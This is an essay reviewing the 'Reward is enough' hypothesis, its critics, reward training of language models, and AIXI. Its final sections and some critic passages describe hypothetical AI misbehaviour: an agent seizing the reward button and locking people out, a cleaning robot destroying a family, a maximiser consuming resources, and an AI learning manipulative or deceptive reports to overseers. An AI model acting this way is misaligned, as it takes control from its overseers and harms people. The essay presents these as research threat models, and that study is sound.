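Two people carrying an awkward object talk about what they see and feel, and they combine words with gestures. Speakers also want their words to have effects. A salesperson learns which words bring sales and a politician learns which words bring votes, but a network trained to predict text gets no signal about whether a sentence had its intended effect. The value of talking also depends on the situation, since a farmer who is discussing farming loses time for the work itself. Some needs are too new for any collection of text to cover, such as finding the most effective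 language to control a new disease.

Silver and colleagues also describe how reward could gradually lead an agent to learn language. An agent that understands "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get an object brought to it. If the agent's food depends on other speakers, it may have to follow complicated directions to find food, give instructions for growing it, negotiate for it, and build long relationships that make the negotiations easier.

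This explains well why an agent living among speakers would gain from learning their language. It does less to explain how a language comes to exist, because the dog, the negotiators and the people giving directions already understand one. Silver and colleagues could reply that the other speakers are reward-maximising agents too, but they would then need to explain how a whole population develops a language together, and they don't. Their doubts about text prediction are also harder to assess now than in 2021, because developers of language models have added reward-based training after pretraining, and the success of these models doesn't show which stage was necessary for which ability.

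### General intelligence

Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers sometimes formalise it by testing an agent in a set of environments with different goals. Silver and colleagues think a single reward in a single environment is enough, provided the environment is complex enough to contain that variety. An animal trying to satisfy its hunger has to forage, fight and flee at different times, and each of these is temporarily a goal in its own right. Similarly, an artificial agent rewarded only for battery life or survival might need many different subgoals.

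Whether maximizing reward requires wider abilities depends on the environment. In a house with a reliable socket, a robot rewarded for battery life does best by staying plugged in. It needs wider abilities only if the power fails, people unplug it, or someone has to earn money for the electricity. The argument therefore depends mostly on the environment being "sufficiently rich", and Silver and colleagues give no measure of richness, only the natural world as an example.

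An agent could also have general abilities and still be of little use to anyone else. A pebble collector that can run a corporation might be capable of medical research, but would have no reason to do any unless it led to pebbles. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that pursuing one fixed reward does not seem to give a general-purpose AI that users can direct. They suggest a reward function that adapts to the user, so that a request to improve someone's fitness would produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

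### The conjecture about learning

So far, the claim covers any agent that earns high reward, however it came to do so. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful trial-and-error learners, placed in complex environments, "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". They write that, if so, this would be a complete path to artificial general intelligence.

Sutton discussed the paper with the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought it should have said how an agent builds models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was about the problem, and added: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

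Silver and colleagues defend the conjecture by arguing that an agent able to keep adjusting its behaviour to raise its return must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly demands. They also think learning is the most natural method, since the world is too varied for designers to program every response in advance.

The hypothesis can hold in an environment where the conjecture fails. Suppose the only reward lies behind a door with a ten-digit code, and wrong guesses give no clues. Maximising reward requires knowing the code, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs five billion guesses on average to find it, which takes about 158 years at one guess a second. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Learning can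 also stall at a local optimum, so "eventually" is an unproven hope about natural environments.

"Reward is enough" explains how an agent can still learn when reward is sparse. A value function gives it feedback long before the reward arrives, and it can also learn to predict its observations or learn by watching others. Reward is "enough" here only in the sense that it's the sole objective, and the agent may use any other information it can get.

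The main evidence for the hypothesis is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, the shapes that stones form, tactics and endgames, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By playing for wins alone, it discovered new openings, learned to play safe when ahead, and balanced influence over the board against secure territory. The same algorithm learned quite different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe and the pieces mobile.

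Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned aspects of object recognition and navigation when trained to maximise their score in Atari video games. Robot arms rewarded for successful grips learned to separate one object from others, adjust a poor grip and follow moving objects.

These results support the claim that one reward can produce several coordinated skills that nobody rewarded separately. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, and Silver and colleagues say the environments were far narrower than those animals face. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaZero's designers had also given it the rules, the set of possible moves and a method for searching through them. AlphaZero used the reward to choose among options that people had already laid out. Silver and Sutton later wrote that agents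 of this generation "did not leap the gap" between simulations with a precise reward and open-ended real-world problems.

Silver and Sutton are still working on the conjecture. Silver's new company, valued at $5 billion in April 2026, is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). Sutton has started his own laboratory to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

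### Prediction, human data and evolution

Silver and colleagues discuss several things other than reward that might be enough, and reject most of them because they don't determine what an agent should do. Learning to find patterns in its observations, or to predict the next one, may help an agent understand its experience very well, but it doesn't give the agent a way to choose actions. They make a related objection to the theory that organisms act to minimise surprise, saying that this aim cannot direct an agent towards a wide range of goals.

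Supervised learning from human examples produces actions, and Silver and colleagues accept that all the abilities of human intelligence might emerge from it with enough data. They doubt that it could produce an agent able to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, or to go far beyond what people already do.

They make a similar objection to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts in the world can find the gaps in its knowledge and test behaviour that the recorded data doesn't contain.

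"Reward is enough" treats evolution as a case of its own hypothesis, with reproductive success as one possible reward and mutation as one way of maximising it. Evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and learning from rewards during life may explain how that brain develops into an adult one.

Silver and colleagues' comparison of reward with human data is not quite even, because they judge reward by what an excellent maximiser would have to be able to do and human data by what a system would probably learn from it. Their style of argument also works for prediction. A network that predicted human writing perfectly would have to continue a physics proof, a chess game and a family quarrel correctly, so it's natural to say that the task "demands" knowledge of all three. Their point about action is still a good reason to think prediction is insufficient by itself, but it doesn't show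 that the knowledge has to come from reward.

### How much follows from "demand"

If an environment demands an ability, then by definition a successful agent there has it. The substantive claim is that particular environments and rewards demand particular abilities. For the squirrel and the kitchen robot, Silver and colleagues say only that the agent would "presumably" need the abilities they list.

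Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, denies this for the kitchen robot. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), he points out that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. The example shows that a reward need not require the abilities its designer had in mind, since a robot that destroys the family has no need to encourage the children to be tidy. It doesn't show that cleanliness can be maximised without intelligence, because such a robot might well need perception and planning. An inspector who punished such behaviour would change the result, but then the need for social skill would come partly from the inspector's judgement.

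The abilities an agent needs also depend on how much reward it has to get. Suppose a squirrel that never bluffs can eat at most 90 nuts in a winter, while one that bluffs can eat 100. A squirrel that eats 95 must be bluffing, but one that eats 85 may not be. Silver and colleagues sometimes discuss agents that maximise reward and sometimes agents that just get a lot of it, and the second kind doesn't need any ability that adds only a little reward.

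Later theorems make "demand" exact for a few abilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as input and succeeds at many goals almost as often as the best possible agent. They prove that one can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot's grip on a slippery can holds 70% of the time. Ask it to bet, before 100 attempts, on either "at most k grips will hold" or "more than k will hold", and then to make the attempts. A competent robot bets on "more" when k is small and switches when k is around 70, and the switching point reveals the probability. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the estimate, then

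|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of subgoals in a goal and δ is how far, as a fraction, the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. For an even chance and a shortfall of 10%, the error is at most about 0.105 with 51 subgoals and 0.053 with 201. If the agent is only good at goals about the very next step, its choices reveal nothing, so it needs no model.

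*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about memory. Suppose two kitchens look the same from the doorway, but the bin is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent reaches the doorway after two steps, and a wrong turn there reduces its reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wrong turn lowers the return from the start by 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. If the agent's memory is the same in both kitchens, it turns left with the same probability p in both. Its average loss is then 4.05(1 − p) in the first kitchen and 4.05p in the second. These add up to 4.05, so at least one is 2.025 or more. An agent that comes within 2 of the best return in both kitchens must therefore remember something that tells them apart.

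These theorems support the general form of the argument by showing that high performance can require an agent to have a certain internal structure. But they assume an agent that performs well on many goals or in several environments, whereas Silver and colleagues start from one reward in one environment and claim that the variety will follow. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for average performance and partial views of the environment, and stresses that an agent is forced to have only the structure its tasks test. None of the three works proves that any reward requires language or social intelligence.

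### Whether the hypothesis could be refuted

In the AIhub interview, Sutton said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, it isn't surprising that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. In TechTalks, Roitblat compared this reasoning to that of the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

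The charge is fair for the word "intelligence" but less so for the list of abilities. Researchers can tell whether an agent uses language without knowing what reward it received, so the claim "an agent that does well in this kitchen will use language" could turn out to be false. Testing it would require fixing the environment, the reward and the required level of success beforehand. Otherwise a defender can always reply that the environment wasn't rich enough or that the agent wasn't good enough. Slides from a McGill University course on the paper make the first reply easy by describing most environments in reinforcement learning research as definitely not rich enough.

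Changing the reward is another way to protect the hypothesis from counterexamples. In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland called the paper a milestone but thought it overlooked the attachment that leads animals to risk their lives for their young. She suggested a small change, so that an agent maximises reward for "me-and-mine". That change may well be right, but if we can explain any awkward behaviour by choosing a new reward, the behaviour no longer tests the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues had ruled out choosing rewards to fit a behaviour when they said they were making the stronger claim.

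The conjecture is easier to support than to refute, because it puts no limit on how long learning may take. Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough if time were unlimited, much as monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce any given text. Strong support would come from an agent that started without human text, lived among people, and learned to speak because speaking brought it more reward. Today's language models can't provide that support, because they are pretrained on human text.

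## Objections that reward alone does not produce intelligence

Objections to "Reward is enough" came within months of its publication. Some critics deny that the reward can be a single number. Others accept any kind of reward but still think that intelligence needs things reward does not supply, such as learning by prediction, structure that evolution or a designer built in, or knowledge taken from other people. Language models have since provided evidence on part of this dispute, because much of their range of abilities comes from human text.

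### One number or a list

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward but reject the assumption that reward is a scalar. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain, reproduce and stay on good terms with its group, and these aims conflict. Vamplew and colleagues propose a vector reward, with one number for each objective, and a utility function that sets the trade-offs between them. They also note that Silver and colleagues suggest several possible rewards for the squirrel and for the kitchen robot, whose reward might be based on its user's diet or approval. An agent with a scalar reward has to pursue one of these or some mixture of them.

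Silver and colleagues had replied to this objection in advance, writing that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They also regarded learning with several objectives as a special case of the general problem of maximising cumulative reward. They argued that a solution to the general problem also covers its special cases, whereas a solution to a special case does not usually generalise.

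Vamplew and colleagues answer that combining objectives with weights misses some of the best compromises, such as the taxi policy that scored 4 for safety and 4 for punctuality, and cannot express strict priorities. On generality, they argue that methods for lists are the more general ones. A method that handles lists also handles single numbers, because a single number is a list of length one, but the reverse is not true.

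The critics are right about that, but their point weakens the hypothesis less than it seems to. An agent with several rewards still has to choose one action, so its utility function must rank the options. If that ranking satisfies the four older axioms, some scalar reward reproduces it, given enough memory. And the 2021 hypothesis requires only that some scalar goals be impossible to pursue well without intelligence.

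Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They also concede that it can produce language, since reward-maximising agents have already developed simple languages with parts that combine. But they think perception, social intelligence, generalisation and the subtler uses of language involve several objectives. In perception, for example, an animal must balance the effort of looking against the harm of a mistake, and this balance may be nonlinear and may change over time.

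A single reward can still produce a shifting balance between eating and watching for predators. Suppose a squirrel's only reward is the number of nuts it eats. It expects to eat 20 more today, and looking around for hawks takes as long as eating one nut. If a hawk is near, the squirrel escapes and goes on eating if it looks, but loses all 20 nuts if it doesn't. Looking therefore leaves it with 19 nuts, while not looking leaves it with 20(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of a hawk, so it should look whenever p is above 5%. Near dusk, with only 4 nuts still to come, it should look only when p is above 25%. The trade-off between eating and looking changes during the day, although the reward stays the same, because looking is only a means of getting nuts.

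The same reply applies to their language example, a speaker who wants to persuade someone without losing that person's trust. If trust brings reward later, losing it already lowers the return. They also point out that a game always has an equilibrium if its payoffs are single numbers, but may have none if they are lists. That makes games with lists of payoffs harder to analyse, but Silver and colleagues did not base their account of social intelligence on equilibria.

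Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument when goals change. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that scores 8 for tidiness and −2 for energy, or a slow route that scores 5 and 0. If both objectives count equally, the fast route wins by 6 to 5. If electricity then becomes more expensive and energy counts three times as much, the fast route is worth 2 and the slow one is still worth 5. A robot that learned the two scores separately can switch immediately, but one that learned only the totals has to learn again because it cannot tell how much of the 6 depended on energy. Silver and colleagues could let the robot observe the price of electricity, which would turn the new goal into a new situation under the old reward. This works only if the price varied enough in training for the robot to learn how it affects the reward.

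Silver and colleagues make the stronger case that a single reward number can produce the abilities they list, but Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that it is a poor way for people to tell a machine what they want.

### The hazard of a single objective

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar reward would be dangerous even if it produced general intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system tasked with making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. Silver and colleagues had presented the pebble collector's increasingly ambitious behaviour as a success and had not discussed the danger. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley presented the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in January 2022.

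The problem also arises in smaller systems. Software that trades a household's solar power might find that bluff bids bring in the most money, although nobody would accept a product that manipulates the market. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and possible harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property, but its engineers are probably not experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for an accident. Vamplew and colleagues want the system to learn good policies for many possible trade-offs, so that the people who are responsible can examine them and choose one. If the choice turns out badly, those people can pick another policy without retraining the system.

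A list of objectives also helps an agent explain its actions. An agent with one reward can report only that its action had the highest expected return, while an agent with several can report that it gave up some speed to avoid a risk to a pedestrian, and what it would have done under different priorities. It can also notice when a trade-off is unfamiliar. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against lost production, it can ask a person what to do or shut down safely, provided there is time.

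These are good reasons for designers to keep objectives separate, but they don't make a powerful agent safe. Someone still has to choose the objectives, and an agent that maximises a utility function over five numbers can exploit whatever the five leave out, as the pebble collector exploits everything that isn't a pebble. Vamplew and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

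### Evolution or a lifetime

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that natural intelligence uses several rewards. Evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but it has produced animals with many drives. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. Even a single nutrient can have several signals, which for salt include its taste, signals from inside the body after swallowing, and the concentration of the blood.

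Part of the brain seems to compare options on a common scale, but Vamplew and colleagues stress that the relative values of those options change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. This is weak evidence against a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues treat an agent's body as part of its environment, so a single reward number can depend on hunger, such as 5 for food when the stomach is empty and 1 when it is full. The objection is stronger if different parts of the brain learn from different signals, because then no single number trains the whole brain.

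In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues do not distinguish between two processes that could both count as maximising reward. One is evolution over many generations, and the other is learning within a lifetime, in which an animal changes its behaviour in response to brain signals, including dopamine.

If "reward is enough" refers to evolution, Byrnes thinks the claim is trivial, because evolution has already produced humans, who have perception and language. "Trivial" is a little too strong, because Silver and colleagues also claim that many different rewards would lead to intelligence. Evolution can't confirm that, since it has only selected for reproduction. But Byrnes is right that a process that needed so many generations gives engineers little guidance.

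If they mean learning within a lifetime, he thinks the claim is mostly false of animals. In his account, the first stages of sensory processing learn by predicting their input, and reward plays no direct role. Some later stages of perception seem to have a separate signal that rewards them for attending to important things, good or bad. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main reward, seem to do almost no learning.

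### The songbird and the spider

Byrnes gives two examples of what goes wrong when a single reward has to guide all learning. In the first, he imagines a songbird that learns from reward both how to sing and how to spend its day, with a fixed brain circuit judging how good the song sounds. If better singing brings more reward, a beginner gets little from practice and goes foraging, although beginners need practice most. If worse singing brings more reward, the bird practises a lot but has a reason to sing badly. If improvement brings the reward, a slow learner gives up practising.

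Byrnes, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg, describes a solution that uses two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

A defender of the 2021 hypothesis could say that a far-sighted bird would need only one reward. Suppose foraging earns a reward of 3 a day, while practising earns 1 a day for 60 days and 10 a day from then on. A bird that practises earns 120 less than a forager over the first 60 days, then 7 more each day, so it is ahead after another 18 days. A bird that knew these numbers would practise. But a young bird has never sung well, and if it learns only from its own rewards, it has no estimate of what singing well is worth. The example is therefore evidence against learning everything from one reward in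 one short life, but not against the claim that practice serves some reward in the long run.

In the other example, a single rule adjusts every connection in a man's brain to make bad events less likely. The man, Ned, goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less attractive to him, as its designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Perception is useful only if it is accurate about unwelcome things, so Byrnes concludes that something other than the main reward has to train it.

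Ned's problem arises because the bad signal comes from seeing the spider. If only bites counted, a man who failed to recognise spiders would get bitten more often, and reward would eventually teach him to recognise them. But bites are rare and some are fatal, so an animal has to rely on warnings that its own brain computes. Once those warnings serve as the reward, the circuits that produce them must not learn to suppress them.

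Byrnes expected Silver and colleagues to reply that a system with many parts would still be reinforcement learning, only of a more sophisticated kind, though he said he had not got that impression from their paper. The reply does fit what they wrote, since they ask only that reward be the sole objective. On that reading, the facts about the brain don't contradict the hypothesis. But "reward is enough" then leaves out what an engineer most needs to know, which is which parts of the system should learn from reward and which should learn from something else. Somebody, or some very long search, has to make that choice for machines, as evolution did for animals.

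Byrnes also sees a safety reason for separate signals. An AI that is inventing a better solar panel might report to its designer as it works. If the same reward shapes both its planning and its choice of words, it may learn to choose words that get the panel built, including manipulative ones. Byrnes would give the part that chooses the words its own signal for clear and honest communication, though he says he has no specific plan for doing this.

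### Where the options come from

Herbert Roitblat, who called the hypothesis circular, also argued in TechTalks that reward can only select among actions an agent can already produce, by making some of them more probable. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar, however useful that would be. In evolution, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the variety to select from. In AI, designers supply it when they decide what a program can represent and do. Pigeons peck at a lighted key in a dark box without any reward, so the famous animal-learning experiments that rewarded them for pecking built on an existing habit.

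Roitblat also complains that the hypothesis is too vague to assess. For example, Silver and colleagues' definition of general intelligence doesn't specify how flexible an agent must be or how many kinds of goal it must achieve. He argues that no number of board games would be enough, because a general intelligence has to invent its own way of representing a problem. In 2021 he wrote that people had supplied the representations for every system so far.

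Reward can lead to new behavior. AlphaZero found openings that nobody had given it, because permitted moves combine into more sequences than any designer has listed. But useful sequences can be hard to find. If the corridor robot picks randomly among its four actions, it has one chance in 4,096 of taking the six right steps in a row. For a task of twenty steps, the chance would be about one in a trillion. Reward cannot strengthen a sequence that the agent never tries, so learning depends heavily on what the agent is inclined to try at the start.

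Glukhov emphasizes what an agent should never try. A kitchen robot cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill, so its designers have to build in the rule themselves. The more the robot can do, the more such rules it needs. This is a strong point about designing robots, but it doesn't show that a robot without the rules would lack intelligence.

Glukhov also places the hypothesis in a line of earlier attempts to explain behaviour by a single principle. B. F. Skinner's behaviourism attributed the behaviour of animals and people to their history of rewards and punishments, and some economic models treat people as seekers of wealth. Glukhov argues that the pursuit of wealth explains neither innovation nor crime, because the typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing and most criminals would earn more from legal work. This is a good argument against treating money as the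 only human reward, but Silver and colleagues allow the reward to be anything, and their claims are about agents that maximise it well, which most people may not do.

### Breadth from human text

In 2021 Silver and colleagues doubted that predicting text could yield the full range of linguistic ability. In 2025, in their essay on the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton wrote that imitating people "is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level". By then a single language model could write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illnesses and summarise legal documents. Agents trained mainly on reward had equalled or beaten people at backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and a racing game, among others, but each had worked in a simulator with a clear score, and none had nearly as wide a range of abilities as a language model.

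The breadth therefore came from human data. That doesn't refute the 2021 paper, because Silver and colleagues had mostly doubted whether a system trained on human examples could go much further than people had. Developers did turn to reward to do that.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Reward training produced most of the proofs, but the human proofs gave it a starting point from which some attempts succeeded. People also created the formal language,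 including its definitions and its library of earlier theorems.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is a purer case in that the model was given no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek set it problems and rewarded correct final answers and use of a required format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began writing longer chains of reasoning and rechecking its steps. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, since the reward did not depend on readability. DeepSeek added some readable examples when it trained the version intended for users.

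The "zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means less than the "zero" in AlphaGo Zero. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a long-standing ambition to build algorithms that surpass people in the hardest domains with no human input, and their program learned Go without studying any human games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network that had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Before it received any reward, it could read the problems, write grammatical explanations and solve about one AIME problem in six.

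| System | What people supplied | What earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules, the possible moves and a search method | Winning the game |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs and the formal language | A proof that the checker accepts |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A network pretrained on text, and problems with known answers | A correct final answer in the right format |

In 2026, developers of general-purpose models still train them on prediction first and then on reward, though they differ in how much reward training they add. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), for example, describes a model with 975 billion parameters that the company pretrained on 45 trillion tokens and then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

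Roitblat's account fits this history. Pretraining gives the network a huge range of plausible things to write, and reward makes the successful ones more common. Without pretraining, a network that chose tokens at random would almost never solve an olympiad problem, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce. Byrnes's account fits too, since he had predicted that general AI would need components that learn by prediction and not from reward.

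A defender can reply that human writing is part of a rich environment. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience, and in the 2021 paper an agent can also learn from others. An agent that started reading because reading raised its return would support the hypothesis. But language models learned from text because their developers chose prediction as the objective, and they were trained on it before they had any reward to pursue. The record so far is good evidence that reward can extend the abilities of a system that is already broadly capable, but poor evidence that it can create that breadth.

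### Silver and Sutton's reading of the history

Silver and Sutton see these events as a detour. In their account, the reward-trained game players belonged to an "era of simulation", whose agents made their own discoveries but only in closed problems with exact rewards. The "era of human data" that followed produced agents with broader abilities but lost this capacity for discovery. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" to combine breadth with discovery, with agents that act in the world for months or years, learn continually, and receive rewards that measure the results of their actions.

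"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues, among other things, that human data will run out. It claims that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model. It describes progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing" but gives no measurements. It also argues that existing data cannot contain new theorems and technologies.

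Silver and Sutton also argue that human judgement limits what a model can learn from reward. Many language models learn from raters who compare answers without seeing the results of using them. An expert reading cake recipes may mark down an unusual one that people would enjoy, and the model then learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the model according to whether people who ate the cake found it tasty, which they call a "grounded" reward. They cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero partly because both already had checks that did not depend on a rater's judgement.

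Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human thinking inherits its mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond each stage, people had to make hypotheses and run experiments. This is a good argument for feedback from the world, but it doesn't show that an agent does better without human knowledge. The people who got beyond Newton had studied his work, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation fails "in isolation", so their essay is compatible with a long pretraining stage followed by a much longer period of experience.

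### A company that leaves out human data

Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded after leaving DeepMind, has a riskier plan. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They suggest that it could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, so this is an investor's account of what might happen. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, describes the aim more modestly, as learning beyond the limits of human-generated data.

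The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to Kahn. In September it confirmed that it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Another, Wojciech Czarnecki, had worked at DeepMind on teams of agents that learned to cooperate in a video game version of capture the flag. This is relevant to the conjecture because Silver and colleagues expected social intelligence and language to come from an environment full of other agents.

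Ineffable has published no results that could test the idea. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast written after the company's computing cluster came online in June 2026, lists no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations. Its median date for a first public result is February 2028, and it gives a 23% chance that nothing will appear by the end of that year. It rates games or simulated environments as the most likely subject, at 33%, and gives mathematics 18%.

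Sutton has taken a different direction at his own company, Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. Like Silver, he wants agents to learn from their own experience. But he and Javed, his co-founder, hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Ineffable, by contrast, plans to train its agent in a world that Huang and Lin describe as "built to teach it".

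### What would count for or against the conjecture

If Ineffable's first result is a program that plays a new game better than any person, it will add little evidence, since AlphaZero achieved similar results in 2017. A program that rebuilt a large part of mathematics from axioms, without any human proofs, would be more impressive. It would show that the 100,000 proofs AlphaProof used were helpful but unnecessary, at least in a field where a computer can check every answer, but it would not show that reward produces general intelligence.

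The 2021 conjecture is about many abilities arising together, so the strongest evidence for it would be a single agent that learned to perceive, plan, cooperate and communicate in one environment and from one reward, and then coped with situations its designers had not prepared. A few useful signals between agents would not be enough, because earlier agents have gone further. It would also matter whether the result held under a different reward, since Silver and colleagues claim that the path to intelligence is robust to that choice. If an agent became general when rewarded for survival but stayed narrow when rewarded for collecting pebbles, much of the credit for its generality would belong to the people who chose the reward.

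Researchers would also have to account for what designers put into the environment. A simulated world can carry human knowledge just as text can, through its objects, the order of its problems and the tools the agent can find. If designers arranged a thousand lessons from easy to hard, much of the ability of an agent that finished them would come from that arrangement.

Silver and colleagues set no time limit on their conjecture, but they did write that powerful learners would produce intelligence "in practice", which implies that the resources required are attainable. Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of the same network in the same environment, with the same reward and the same amount of computing, after pretraining only one of them on human text. They would fix the tasks and the pass mark beforehand, then repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times the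 computing. If the copy without text kept closing the gap, the conjecture would look plausible. If that copy stayed narrow at every scale while the pretrained one became general, the conjecture would look false for engineering purposes. Sutton could still object that the simulator was too small a world, in which case the failure would be stronger evidence against Ineffable's method than against his own.

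## The assumption that an agent trained on reward will want reward

The pebble collector in "Reward is enough" can earn more reward only by collecting more pebbles. A real agent might also be able to earn it by taking over whatever counts the pebbles. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed levers to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. Whether a capable agent would do this depends on whether it aims at reward or at the things that earned reward in training. The most developed argument that it would aim at reward begins with an agent that certainly does, because its inventor wrote reward into its rule for choosing actions.

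### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI around 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. It is more a theory than an algorithm, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts it, because no computer could calculate its choices exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far, and it gives the shorter of the remaining ones more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. In simplified form, AIXI chooses the plan p that maximises

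Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

The sum runs over every program q that fits the history, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q from now until a fixed final step. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A safe plan yields a reward of 10 in either environment, while a risky plan yields nothing if the shorter program is correct and 60 if the longer one is. The risky plan's expected reward is 12, so AIXI chooses it.

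No agent earns more than AIXI on average under these weights, but another agent may beat it in a particular environment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example with two environments. In the first, the agent's first move leads either to a "heaven" of constant reward or to a "hell" of none, and the second swaps the two outcomes, so no agent can do well in both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence defined as average reward over all such environments.

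Hutter also anticipated much of the 2021 hypothesis. He argued that a reward maximiser of this kind should be creative and reason logically, because these abilities help it collect reward, though he said most such claims still needed proof. A rough approximation of AIXI had by then learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

### Why AIXI would take the button

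AIXI receives a numerical reward with each observation. Its programmers might send the reward by pressing a button whenever AIXI does something they like. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, points out that controlling the button is a better way to get reward than working out what the programmers want.

AIXI could reach this conclusion by ordinary learning. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that one of the programs AIXI considers is the theory that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This theory is true, so experience will tend to rule out competing theories. If a plan would then let AIXI seize the computer and keep people away from it for good, that plan has the highest expected total reward, so AIXI chooses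 it.

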